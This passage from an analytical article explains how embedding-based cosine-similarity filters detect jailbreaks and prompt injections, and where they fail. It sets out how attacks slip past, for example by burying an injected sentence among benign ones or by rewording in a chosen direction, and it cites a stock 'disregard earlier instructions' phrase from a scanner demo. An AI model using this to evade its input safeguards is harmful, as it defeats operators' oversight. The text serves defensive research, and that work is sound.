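# How robust are cosine-similarity safety classifiers to new and adversarial prompts?

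## What is a cosine-similarity safety classifier?

A cosine-similarity safety classifier, or similarity detector for short, decides whether a prompt is harmful by measuring how closely it resembles stored examples of harmful text. An encoder model turns each text into a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in space. If the arrow for a new prompt points in nearly the same direction as the arrow for a known attack, the detector flags the prompt. Developers mostly use these detectors to filter prompts before they reach the large language models behind chatbots and software agents.

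Cosine-similarity safety classifiers are meant to catch two overlapping kinds of prompts. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give output that its safety training should prevent. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) distinguish direct injection, where the attacker types the instructions into the prompt, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants them in an outside source that the model later reads. They attribute the weakness to the fact that instructions and data reach the model in the same human language, with no firm boundary between them, and the model tends to follow instructions wherever they appear.

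The success rate of such attacks varies widely between models. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) tested 94 injection prompts on ten small open models. None of the prompts worked on six of the models, in some cases because the model returned nothing, while 71% worked on the smaller of two Qwen 3 models. An organisation with a small budget usually cannot retrain a weak model, but it can add an input filter that checks each prompt and either blocks it or passes it to the model.

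There are several ways to build that filter. The oldest is a list of rules that match known attack phrases. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), rules are fast and precise on known vocabulary, but attackers can evade them by using synonyms. A second option is a language model fine-tuned as a classifier, which the same paper finds handles paraphrases better but flags many legitimate questions about attacks. A third is to have a general-purpose language model classify the prompt. A fourth is the similarity detector, which is appealing because it should recognise reworded attacks without anyone having to train a classifier.

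### Embeddings and the cosine

An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that an encoder model assigns to a text or image, so that similar items get similar vectors. Each encoder produces a list of fixed length, however long the prompt is. The three encoders used in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (Ayub and Majumdar, 2024) produce 384, 1,024 and 1,536 numbers per prompt.

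An encoder's training determines which texts it treats as similar. Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) explain in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* that some encoders are trained to place similar texts close together, and others to place questions close to their answers. Neither goal concerns harm, so a similarity detector relies on harmful prompts happening to resemble one another by a measure built for search.

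Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it, so most systems scale every embedding to length 1 beforehand. The cosine is then the dot product $a\cdot b$, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.

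For vectors of length 1, straight-line distance gives the same information as cosine similarity, because $\lVert a-b\rVert^2=2-2\cos(a,b)$. The two measures can disagree when vectors differ in length. Galinkin and Sablotny tried both on the same task and dropped straight-line distance because its results were poor, which suggests that their embeddings differed in length.

### From prompt to verdict

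The builder first chooses an encoder and then has to keep using it, because vectors from different encoders are not comparable. In *Security scanner for LLM prompts*, the developer deadbits warns users of Vigil, an open-source scanner with a similarity module, that the search fails unless it uses the same encoder that produced the stored embeddings.

The reference set is the stored embeddings of known harmful prompts or concepts. In the process Jaiswal and colleagues describe, builders collect attacks from public repositories, research datasets and red-team exercises (organised attempts to break a system), embed each one, and store the vectors in a database with a label for the type of threat. They do this once, before the detector processes any traffic.

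The same encoder embeds each new prompt, and the detector computes a score from the prompt's cosine similarity to the stored vectors. It flags the prompt if the score is at or above the threshold. Vigil's documentation includes an example lookup for a three-word command telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. The scanner lists the closest stored attacks with their distances, where 0 means identical. The top match is the same command, at a distance of 0.000003. The next matches replace one word with a synonym and have distances of 0.03 to 0.07. A rule that searched for the exact phrase would have missed these variants.

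The threshold has no natural value. Two random vectors in 1,024 dimensions would have a cosine close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, but real prompts score much higher against one another because they share a language and a tone. So the builder chooses the threshold using a validation set, a collection of labelled prompts set aside for this. A common method is to decide what share of harmless prompts the classifier may block, say 1%, and choose the threshold that catches the most attacks within that limit.

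### Three scoring rules

Write $f(x)$ for the embedding of prompt $x$, scaled to length 1, and $c_1,\dots,c_N$ for the reference set, scaled in the same way. The nearest-reference rule takes the best match:

$$s(x)=\max_i f(x)\cdot c_i$$

This is the rule in the multilingual filter of Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, which compares each query with 13,811 stored English attacks. The class-average rule first collapses the reference set into its mean and then compares the prompt with that:

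$$s(x)=\frac{f(x)\cdot m}{\lVert m\rVert},\qquad m=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i$$

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) uses an average of this kind. The system uses the score to choose how strict a set of standing instructions to give the language model along with the prompt, rather than to block the prompt outright.

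Under the stored-direction rule, the detector keeps a single vector $r$ that stands for harm, or for refusal, and need not be the average of any prompts:

$$s(x)=\cos(h(x),r)$$

Here $h(x)$ is usually a vector taken from inside the language model itself. For example, Wong and colleagues describe a check that compares a model's internal activity with a stored "safety" vector to detect when the model drifts towards unsafe output.

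The choice of rule can reverse the classifier's decision. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the reference set contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the threshold is 0.8, so a prompt must be within about 37 degrees of its target to match. The average of the two references is (0.5, 0.5), which points halfway between them.

| Prompt | Nearest-reference score | Verdict | Class-average score | Verdict |
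|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | flagged | 0.71 | passed |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | passed | 1.00 | flagged |

The class-average rule misses the prompt (1, 0), even though it is an exact copy of a stored attack. The nearest-reference rule misses (0.71, 0.71), which blends two known attacks without being close to either. Averaging works when harmful prompts form a single cluster, but if they form several, the mean can fall where no harmful prompt lies.

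Some detectors fall between the two rules. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) group harmful examples into clusters and average each cluster, then do the same for harmless examples. A new prompt's score depends on its cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) to the nearest harmful average, $d_h$, and to the nearest harmless average, $d_b$. At a cut-off of one half, their formula flags a prompt exactly when $d_h\le d_b$. Adding harmless examples lets the detector test whether a prompt is closer to attacks than to ordinary use, instead of only whether it is close to an attack. This matters for benign lookalikes, which are harmless prompts that contain words or topics typical of harmful ones.

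### Counting the errors

A detector can miss a harmful prompt or flag a harmless one. Suppose someone tests a detector on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. For example, a detector that flags 80 of 100 harmful prompts and 30 of 1,000 harmless ones has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 3%. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never lowers them, so one rate means little without the other.

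Most traffic is harmless, so even a 3% false-positive rate can make most flags wrong. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, a million prompts would produce 800 correct flags and about 30,000 false ones. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, would then be under 3%, compared with 73% (80 out of 110) in the table above. Many papers report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Because precision depends on the proportion of harmful prompts, F1 scores from test sets with different proportions can't be compared directly.

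AUC measures a detector's performance without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5. AUC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it averages over thresholds that nobody would use, so a detector with a good AUC may still catch few attacks when its operator requires a false positive rate of 1%.

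### The same measure on other material

The simplest cosine-similarity safety classifiers compare text with a set of reference texts. Image filters make the same kind of comparison for images. The best known is the safety filter released with the image generator Stable Diffusion, which compares an image's embedding with stored embeddings of forbidden concepts. Other detectors use vectors from the language model they protect instead of a separate encoder.

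Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built HiddenDetect, a cosine-similarity classifier for models that read both images and text. It works on hidden states, the vectors that a model computes at each layer while it processes a prompt. The researchers first collect words that the model uses when it refuses, such as "sorry" and "cannot". They then form a refusal vector with one entry for every word in the model's vocabulary, set to 1 for refusal words and 0 for the rest. For a new prompt, the detector takes the hidden state at the last position in each layer and multiplies it by the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final layer into word scores. The result also has one entry per vocabulary word, so the detector can compute its cosine with the refusal vector, which gives one number per layer.

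The classifier uses only some of the model's layers. To choose them, its builders run a handful of safe and unsafe examples through the model and find the range of layers where the gap between the two groups is wider than at the final layer. For each new prompt, the classifier calculates the area under the curve of cosines across that range and flags the prompt if the area exceeds a threshold. This checks whether the model is already tending towards a refusal before it generates any text. Jiang and colleagues report an average AUC over four test sets of 0.92 on LLaVA and 0.83 on Qwen-VL.

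*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang et al., 2024) compares gradients. A gradient describes how changing each of a model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) would make a given reply more or less likely. The method computes the gradient for a prompt paired with the reply "Sure". Xie and colleagues observed that, for certain parameters, the gradients from unsafe prompts point in similar directions, while those from safe prompts do not.

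This classifier uses two unsafe prompts and two safe ones as references. It splits the gradient of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters into about 2.5 million slices, one for each row and column of its parameter matrices, and averages the two unsafe gradients within each slice. It keeps a slice only if the unsafe prompts' cosine similarity to this average exceeds the safe prompts' by more than 1, out of a possible 2. About 12% of the rows and 4% of the columns meet this condition. A new prompt's score is the mean cosine similarity between its gradient and the stored averages over those slices, and the classifier flags the prompt as unsafe if the score exceeds 0.25.

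On XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts designed to expose over-cautious models, GradSafe reached 95% recall and 86% precision. That works out to about 32 false alarms among the 250 safe prompts, a false positive rate near 13%. This is a striking result for a classifier built from four example prompts, but a service with mostly harmless users could hardly run with that false positive rate.

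### Trained classifiers and activation probes

Much of the published evidence on robustness comes from two related methods, trained embedding classifiers and activation probes, which use similar vectors but decide differently. A trained embedding classifier is a model fitted to labelled embeddings. The simplest is logistic regression, which computes $\sigma(w\cdot f(x)+b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Like a cosine-similarity classifier, it compares the prompt's embedding with a direction, $w$, but training chooses $w$ and the offset $b$ to separate harmful from harmless examples, so the classifier can ignore parts of the embedding that carry topic or style. A random forest, another common choice, combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which splits on individual entries of the embedding. An activation probe is a simple classifier fitted to a language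 model's hidden states. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) trains one on hidden states and attention outputs from all layers.

Both decision rules can be applied to hidden states. *SALLIE* (2026), a study of jailbreak and injection detection, includes both among its baselines. The first is a class-average rule, which measures how much closer a hidden state lies to the mean of known attacks than to the mean of harmless prompts. The second is a logistic-regression probe on a single layer.

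The early work on trained embedding classifiers dates from late 2024. Ayub and Majumdar gathered 467,057 prompts, 23.5% of them malicious, and fitted three kinds of classifier to embeddings from three encoders. When they reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, they found no clean boundary between malicious and harmless prompts, which suggests that any rule relying on a single average may separate them poorly. However, one of their two-dimensional views kept only about a quarter of the variation, so some separation may have been lost. Their best classifier, a random forest, had an AUC of 0.764, with recall and precision both reported as 0.867.

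These three figures cannot all describe the malicious class. On that mix of prompts, a detector with 86.7% recall and 86.7% precision would flag about 4% of harmless prompts. Its AUC would then be at least 0.83, because every attack it flagged scores higher than every harmless prompt it let through. The 0.867 is most likely an average over malicious and harmless prompts, in which case the detector caught a smaller share of attacks.

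Galinkin and Sablotny compared the two approaches directly. Their similarity detector stored both jailbreaks and harmless prompts, and gave each new prompt the label of its closest match. All the test prompts came from the same pool as the stored and training examples.

| Detector | Encoder | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest match by cosine | NV-Embed | 88.0% | 3.1% | 0.79 |
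| Trained neural network | NV-Embed | 86.9% | 2.4% | 0.82 |
| Trained random forest | Snowflake | 78.1% | 0.9% | 0.83 |

With the encoder held fixed, training improved the results only a little. The neural network had a slightly lower false positive rate, but its recall was about one point lower. The random forest had the best F1 score because it produced far fewer false positives, though it missed nearly twice as many jailbreaks.

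Trained embedding classifiers depend on their encoder, just as similarity detectors do. If an attack's embedding does not reflect its meaning, no decision rule can correct the error. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a trained embedding classifier, relies on a preprocessing step that decodes disguised text before it reaches the encoder. With that step switched off, recall on harmful prompts written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, fell from 100% to 7%.

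### Why developers choose similarity detectors

The first advantage of text-based detectors is that they need little computation. Comparing one prompt with 13,811 stored vectors of 1,024 numbers takes about 14 million multiplications, and the whole reference set fits in about 57 megabytes. A language model with 7 billion parameters does several hundred times as much arithmetic for every token (a word or piece of a word). The encoder adds some computation, but encoders tend to be small. GradSafe, by contrast, has to compute gradients through the full language model for each prompt, and HiddenDetect needs access to hidden states, which companies that sell their models as an online service do not normally expose.

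A similarity detector also requires no training and no change to the model it protects, so a small team can put one in front of a commercial model whose workings the team cannot see. Galinkin and Sablotny add that the approach has spread in industry partly because security staff are used to matching traffic against a list of known threats.

The list is also easy to extend. When a new jailbreak turns up on a forum, the operator embeds it and adds it to the reference set, which takes one request to the server in Vigil. Under the nearest-reference rule, the new attack then scores 1, and no other prompt's score can fall, because a maximum over more references is never smaller. Every prompt that was flagged before stays flagged, but the false positive rate can only stay the same or rise as the set grows, unless the operator raises the threshold and gives up some recall. Under the class-average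 rule, a new example shifts the mean only slightly if the set is large, so the attack that prompted the update may still pass.

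## Why can a harmful prompt get a low similarity score?

Under the nearest-reference rule, a prompt's score is the cosine of the angle between its embedding and the closest embedding of a stored attack. An exact copy of a stored attack scores 1, but other harmful prompts can score low even when a person would immediately recognize the danger. The reference set may contain nothing like the prompt, or the encoder may place two texts with the same meaning far apart. The score can also depend on things that have little to do with harm, such as the prompt's length or what else it contains.

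The calculations below use 1,024 dimensions and a threshold of 0.66, the settings in the multilingual filter of Alanova and colleagues.

### Each reference covers a small region

A cosine of 0.66 corresponds to an angle of 48.7 degrees, so each stored attack catches only the prompts whose embeddings lie within that angle of its own. On a circle, this range covers 27% of all directions, so four well-placed stored attacks would cover all of them.

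In high-dimensional space, a far smaller share of directions lies close to any given one. The cosine of two random directions in 1,024 dimensions has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{1024}\approx 0.031$, so 0.66 is about 21 standard deviations out. *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers* (Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay, 2024) gives the standard bound that at least $1-\frac{2}{c}e^{-c^2/2}$ of the volume of a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1 lies within $c/\sqrt{d-1}$ of its equator. With $d=1024$ and $c=5$, all but about 1.5 millionths of the volume lies within 0.16 of the equator, whichever direction is the pole. The share of directions within 48.7 degrees (a cosine of 0.66) of a given reference is about 1 in $10^{129}$, and all 13,811 references together cover less than 1 in $10^{124}$.

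Encoders place real prompts in a small part of the embedding space. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that random pairs of Reddit comments had an average cosine of 0.520 under the encoder BGE-base. This corresponds to an angle of 59 degrees, compared with 90 for random directions. A few thousand references can therefore catch many harmful prompts. But texts also cluster by subject and style, so a harmful request on a subject missing from the reference set can still fall outside every region the references cover.

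Adding references widens the coverage but also raises the false positive rate. When Alanova and colleagues used their full reference set instead of a quarter of it, recall on attacks machine-translated into Russian rose from 65% to 82%, while the false positive rate rose from 23% to 44%. On English prompts, recall rose from 95% to 98% and the false positive rate from 63% to 80%, and no service could run with false positive rates this high.

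The choice of examples matters as well as their number. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines detectors that read a language model's internal state and fit an isolation forest, a method for spotting outliers, to a set of reference prompts. These detectors don't use cosine rules, but they depend on stored examples in a similar way. The researchers kept the test prompts fixed and redrew the references at random. Overall AUC changed relatively little, so an operator who looked only at that figure would not have noticed that detection of one family of attacks on the model Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers also counted how many malicious references were closer to each prompt than its nearest harmless reference. On three other models, this count was lower for attacks from that family than for harmless prompts, so the attacks looked less suspicious.

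### Cosine similarity is an imperfect measure of meaning

A harmful prompt can get a low score even when its subject is well covered, if cosine similarity itself is misleading. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows how badly it can mislead in a simple case, the linear models behind some recommender systems. Such a model gives every user and every item a vector, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two. Training fits the predictions to the data and adds a penalty, called regularisation, to keep the model from fitting noise.

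One common penalty depends only on the combined matrix that produces the predictions. Suppose someone multiplies the first coordinate of every item vector by 10 and divides the first coordinate of every user vector by 10. Every dot product stays the same, and so does the penalty, so training has no reason to prefer one version over the other. The cosines between items, however, change completely:

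| Version of the same model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| First coordinate times 10 | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 0.98 |
| Second coordinate times 10 | (1, 10) | (1, −10) | −0.98 |

Steck and colleagues work out an extreme case in which one permissible scaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. A second type of penalty, applied to the user and item vectors separately, removes the freedom to choose a scaling and gives a unique answer. Whether that answer measures similarity well is still an open question.

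This arbitrariness mostly doesn't affect text encoders trained on the cosine itself. Stretching one axis changes their training objective, so training settles the scale. Steck and colleagues recommend training on the cosine as a remedy. Their warning applies more strongly to detectors that take cosines between a language model's hidden states, because the model learned those vectors to predict text, and nothing in that training requires the angles between them to mean anything. Steck and colleagues prove their result only for linear models, but they expect deep models to have similar or worse problems.

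Encoders trained for similarity rank sentence pairs much as people do. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six popular encoders with human ratings of sentence pairs on a scale from 0 to 1, and found rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.86. However, the cosine values were not comparable between encoders. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 under one encoder and 0.189 under another. A threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the test pairs with all-mpnet and 84.5% with gte-base, although people rated only 24.5% of the pairs that highly.

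A threshold copied from another system can miss most attacks or flag nearly everything. Tacheny corrects for this by fitting an increasing function that converts each encoder's cosines into human ratings. Thresholds can then be transferred between systems, but the correction doesn't catch attacks that were missed before. An increasing function keeps scores in the same order, so a detector whose threshold is adjusted to match flags the same prompts. The order also varies between encoders. Any two encoders Tacheny compared disagreed about which of two text pairs was more similar in 8% to 15% of cases.

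Cosine similarity can also systematically underestimate how similar two uses of a common word are. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) studied the vectors that BERT, an early language model, assigns to single words in context. They took pairs of sentences containing the same word and used a cosine threshold, tuned on training examples, to predict whether the word had the same meaning in both. For the most frequent words, human judges found the same meaning in 54% of pairs, while the cosine rule found it in only 25%. More frequent words still had lower cosines after the researchers controlled for part of speech (noun or verb) and number of senses.

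Zhou and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. BERT's vectors for a common word spread over a larger region than those for a rare word, which they confirmed on 39,621 words. A fixed angle around any one vector then covers a smaller share of the region, so more true matches fall outside it. This is the coverage problem at the level of single words. They did not test encoders trained on whole sentences, so it is only a guess that requests in very common words escape similarity detectors for this reason. Their method of checking still applies to those detectors, because a threshold that works tolerably on average (theirs was right 66% of the time) can fail badly on one identifiable group of inputs.

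Cosine similarity also adds up every kind of resemblance. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, rotate word vectors onto interpretable axes and split each cosine into one contribution per axis. The words "ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine of 0.485, of which 0.296 comes from an axis for the spectrum. "Ultraviolet" and "spacecraft" have a cosine of 0.260, more than half of which comes from an axis for space. A prompt's similarity to a stored attack can likewise come from its subject, tone or intent, but the detector uses only the total. A harmful request therefore scores lower when its style is unfamiliar, and a benign prompt that resembles an attack still scores for the shared subject.

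### All embeddings have a common part

Embeddings crowd together because they all share a component, which makes the average of the vectors of many unrelated texts far from zero. Mu and Viswanath (2017) reported this in *All-but-the-Top* for word vectors that were fixed for each word. The mean was between a sixth and a half as long as a typical word vector. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found a stronger effect in models whose word vectors depend on context. In the last layer of GPT-2, two random words had a cosine close to 1. Ethayarajh pointed out that a raw cosine therefore has to be compared with a baseline, since a score of 0.95 indicates difference when random pairs average 0.99.

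The shared part can be put into a formula. Suppose it accounts for a share $m$ of every embedding's squared length. Let $u$ be the shared direction and $g(x)$ the specific part of prompt $x$, perpendicular to $u$ and scaled to length 1. Then

$$f(x)=\sqrt{m}\,u+\sqrt{1-m}\,g(x)$$

and the cosine between a prompt and a reference is

$$s=m+(1-m)\,r$$

where $r$ is the cosine of their specific parts. With $m=0.5$, two prompts with nothing specific in common score 0.5. To reach a threshold of 0.66, $r$ must be at least $(0.66-0.5)/0.5=0.32$.

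The value of $m$ differs widely between current encoders. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences in 38 encoders and found means with lengths from 0.19 to 0.86. They deliberately added encoders with large means, so the sample is not typical of the field. Squaring the length gives $m$:

| Encoder | Length of mean | $m$ | $r$ needed to score 0.66 |
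|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | 0.72 | below 0 |

With the last encoder, a threshold of 0.66 would flag unrelated prompts. The shared direction also depends little on language. For the same encoder, the mean over ten languages had a cosine similarity of 0.973 with the English mean.

The shared part does harm mainly because $m$ varies between kinds of text. If $m$ were constant, the builder could adjust the threshold to compensate. For bge-base-en-v1.5, the Wikipedia sentences give $m\approx 0.35$, but Liu and Shu's Reddit comments, which came from two political forums and so had more in common, give about 0.52. The Reddit figure comes from the average cosine of random pairs, which is almost exactly the squared length of their mean. A threshold chosen on one kind of text is therefore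 stricter or looser on another.

Text length also affects cosine similarity. Liu and Shu cut 20,000 comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, which kept the commenters and topics the same at each length. Under BGE, the average cosine rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150. Longer comments lay closer to the shared direction. Under all-mpnet-base-v2, the average varied little with length, staying between 0.125 and 0.151.

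An unequal share can push a harmful prompt below the threshold by itself. If the prompt has share $m_x$ and the reference $m_c$, the score becomes

$$s=\sqrt{m_x m_c}+\sqrt{(1-m_x)(1-m_c)}\;r$$

Suppose the specific part of a prompt has a cosine of 0.4 with that of a stored attack. If the prompt and the attack both have a share of 0.5, the score is 0.70 and the detector flags the prompt. If the prompt's share is only 0.3, perhaps because it is very short, the score is 0.62 and the prompt passes, even though its specific part is just as close to the attack's.

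The shared part also helps explain why references cover as much as they do. Suppose $m=0.5$ and the specific parts vary in only 50 independent directions. About 1% of random prompts would then have a specific cosine of 0.32 or more with a given reference. One reference would catch a useful number of prompts, and thousands together would catch almost all prompts, including harmless ones. The high false positive rates in Alanova and colleagues' test of reference-set size are consistent with this. Subtracting the mean is one possible correction, but it also changes the scores of harmless prompts.

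### One vector stands for the whole prompt

A detector that embeds a prompt once gets a single vector for the whole prompt. If a harmful request sits inside a long, otherwise ordinary text, the vector mostly reflects the ordinary text. This is common in indirect injection, where an attacker plants a few sentences in a web page or an email.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, work out how far such a vector moves away from its parts. They treat a text's embedding as the average of its sentences' embeddings, each of length 1. If the $k$ sentences have an average cosine of $b$ with one another, then the average cosine between the text and its sentences is

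$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\,b}{k}}$$

which follows from expanding the squared length of the average. The more the sentences differ, the smaller $b$ is, and the less the text resembles any of them.

The table shows how this affects a detector by comparing two texts of the same length. In the first, one sentence is an exact copy of a stored attack, and every pair of sentences has a cosine similarity of 0.35. In the second, every sentence is harmless.

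| Sentences | Score with one harmful sentence | Score with none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

At eight sentences, the harmful text scores 0.657 before rounding, just under the threshold. Lowering the threshold would help less as the texts get longer, because the harmless text's score rises while the harmful text's score falls. The gap between the two scores is 0.65 for single sentences and 0.05 for texts of 20 sentences. Gao and colleagues prove a related general result, that averaging over more vectors brings all the resulting embeddings closer together.

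Real encoders process the whole text at once and combine vectors for its tokens, sometimes with unequal weights, rather than averaging separate sentences. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) inserts irrelevant passages at different places in a document to measure how position affects the embedding. To test their theorem, Gao and colleagues joined ten sentences from scientific papers into one text, embedded it with bge-large, and compared the result with the embeddings of the separate sentences. Across 600 such texts, the more varied the sentences were, the farther the text's embedding tended to be from theirs (rank correlation 0.88). This supports the trend in the table, though not its exact numbers.

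Mixing subjects lowers a harmful prompt's similarity score, which is why some detectors score a prompt in segments. Length alone does not have this effect, because a long prompt that stays on one harmful subject has a high $b$ and its embedding keeps its direction.

### What the scoring step guarantees

The cosine rule guarantees that a flagged prompt stays flagged if a rewrite moves its embedding only slightly. Angles obey the triangle inequality, so the angle from a rewritten prompt to a reference is at most the angle from the original prompt to the reference plus the angle between the two versions. Suppose the original scores 0.80, which is an angle of 36.9 degrees. The threshold is at 48.7 degrees, so the embedding can move by 11.8 degrees in any direction without crossing it. The cosine of 11.8 degrees is about 0.98, so any rewrite whose embedding has a cosine of at least 0.98 with the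 original stays flagged.

In general, for a prompt with score $s$ above a threshold $\tau$, the rewrite stays flagged if its cosine with the original is at least

$$s\tau+\sqrt{1-s^2}\,\sqrt{1-\tau^2}$$

| Original score | Room to move | Cosine needed between versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3.1° | 0.999 |
| 0.80 | 11.8° | 0.979 |
| 0.90 | 22.9° | 0.921 |
| 1.00 | 48.7° | 0.660 |

The guarantee holds for any number of references, since one reference within range is enough. The same formula applies to harmless prompts that score below the threshold. For example, a harmless prompt that scores 0.50 stays unflagged after any rewrite whose cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.981.

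These figures describe the worst case, where the embedding moves directly away from the reference. A random movement in 1,024 dimensions is almost perpendicular to that direction. If a rewrite has a cosine of 0.90 with the original and the change has a random direction, the new score is close to $0.80\times 0.90=0.72$, and the detector still flags it. On average, the score reaches the threshold only when the cosine between the versions falls to about 0.83. An attacker who can choose the direction needs a much smaller change, so tests with accidental rewording can make a detector look more robust than it is.

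Detectors that copy the label of the closest reference, harmful or harmless, have a different margin. The label stays the same as long as the prompt's embedding moves by less than half the difference between its distances to the nearest harmful and nearest harmless references. If the nearest harmful reference is 30 degrees away and the nearest harmless one is 34 degrees away, the margin is 2 degrees. Including harmless references that resemble attacks helps the detector tell the two classes apart, but it also narrows the margin for nearby attacks.

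Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, give the general theory for classifiers that take a vote among the $k$ closest examples. They define an input's robustness radius as the distance to the nearest input that gets a different label. Where the two classes overlap, so that neither label is certain, this radius shrinks to zero as the number of examples grows, for any fixed $k$. This happens because more data fills the space with examples of both classes, so an example with the other label is always close by. Accuracy in the same region can remain high.

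The radius recovers if $k$ grows fast enough with the data. Wang and colleagues show that $k$ of the order of $\sqrt{dn\log n}$ is enough to make the classifier about as robust as the best possible rule for the data, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ the number of examples. For 1,024 dimensions and 13,811 examples, ignoring constants, $k$ would be about 11,600, so most of the examples would vote on each input. Wang and colleagues call such values too high for practical use. A classifier that uses a single nearest neighbour is robust if examples with different labels lie far apart and new inputs lie close to stored ones. Benign prompts that resemble harmful ones violate the first condition, and new kinds of attack violate the second.

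*Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, the robustness of these classifiers also depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data really vary. According to Wang and colleagues, that work found that attacks become more effective as this number rises.

### The encoder is the weak point

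Every guarantee so far concerns movements of the embedding, but an attacker changes the text. For images, nearest-neighbour rules can compare the pixels directly, so a small change to the image is also a small change in what the rule compares. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) tested such a rule on handwritten digits. When the changes were large enough to reduce a specially hardened neural network's accuracy to 0%, the nearest-neighbour rule was still right 78% of the time. The researchers then designed an attack against the rule itself. To fool the rule, this attack had to change what the images showed, and they began to look like digits of the target class.

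A similarity detector for text first encodes each text as an embedding, then compares the embeddings. The guarantee would protect against rewording if texts with the same meaning always had embeddings with a cosine similarity of about 0.98. Encoder training brings the embeddings of such texts closer together on average, but it doesn't limit how far apart any given pair can be.

Measured paraphrases fall well short of the similarity needed to guarantee that a flagged prompt stays flagged. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) used two language models to reword mathematical statements, and the new versions had cosines of roughly 0.62 to 0.78 with the originals. The researchers took these values as a sign that the meaning had survived. They used an SBERT encoder, and cosines from that family are often low because the shared component is small.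 But even with a larger shared component of $m=0.5$, and 0.70 as the cosine of the specific parts, the total is only 0.85. A prompt that scores 0.80 is not guaranteed to stay flagged after a change of that size, though many will, since a paraphrase usually keeps the subject.

Ordinary benchmarks don't fully measure this sensitivity. *PTEB* (2025) has language models paraphrase the test sentences of embedding benchmarks before scoring the encoders. Across 25 languages, every encoder had a lower average score on the paraphrases than on the original sentences. Some of the loss may come from faulty paraphrases, since human raters judged only 70% of the paraphrases in Hausa, and 84% in Swahili and French, similar enough to the originals.

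Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, makes the most direct comparison, testing whether an edit that changes the meaning moves the embedding further than one that preserves it. It did in 98% to 100% of cases for long paragraphs from a question-answering dataset, but in only 20% to 30% for short, deliberately difficult queries. In most of those short queries, rewording moved the embedding at least as far as changing the meaning did, so no threshold on the cosine between two versions could have separated the two kinds of edit.

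## How well do detectors recognise attacks from a new source?

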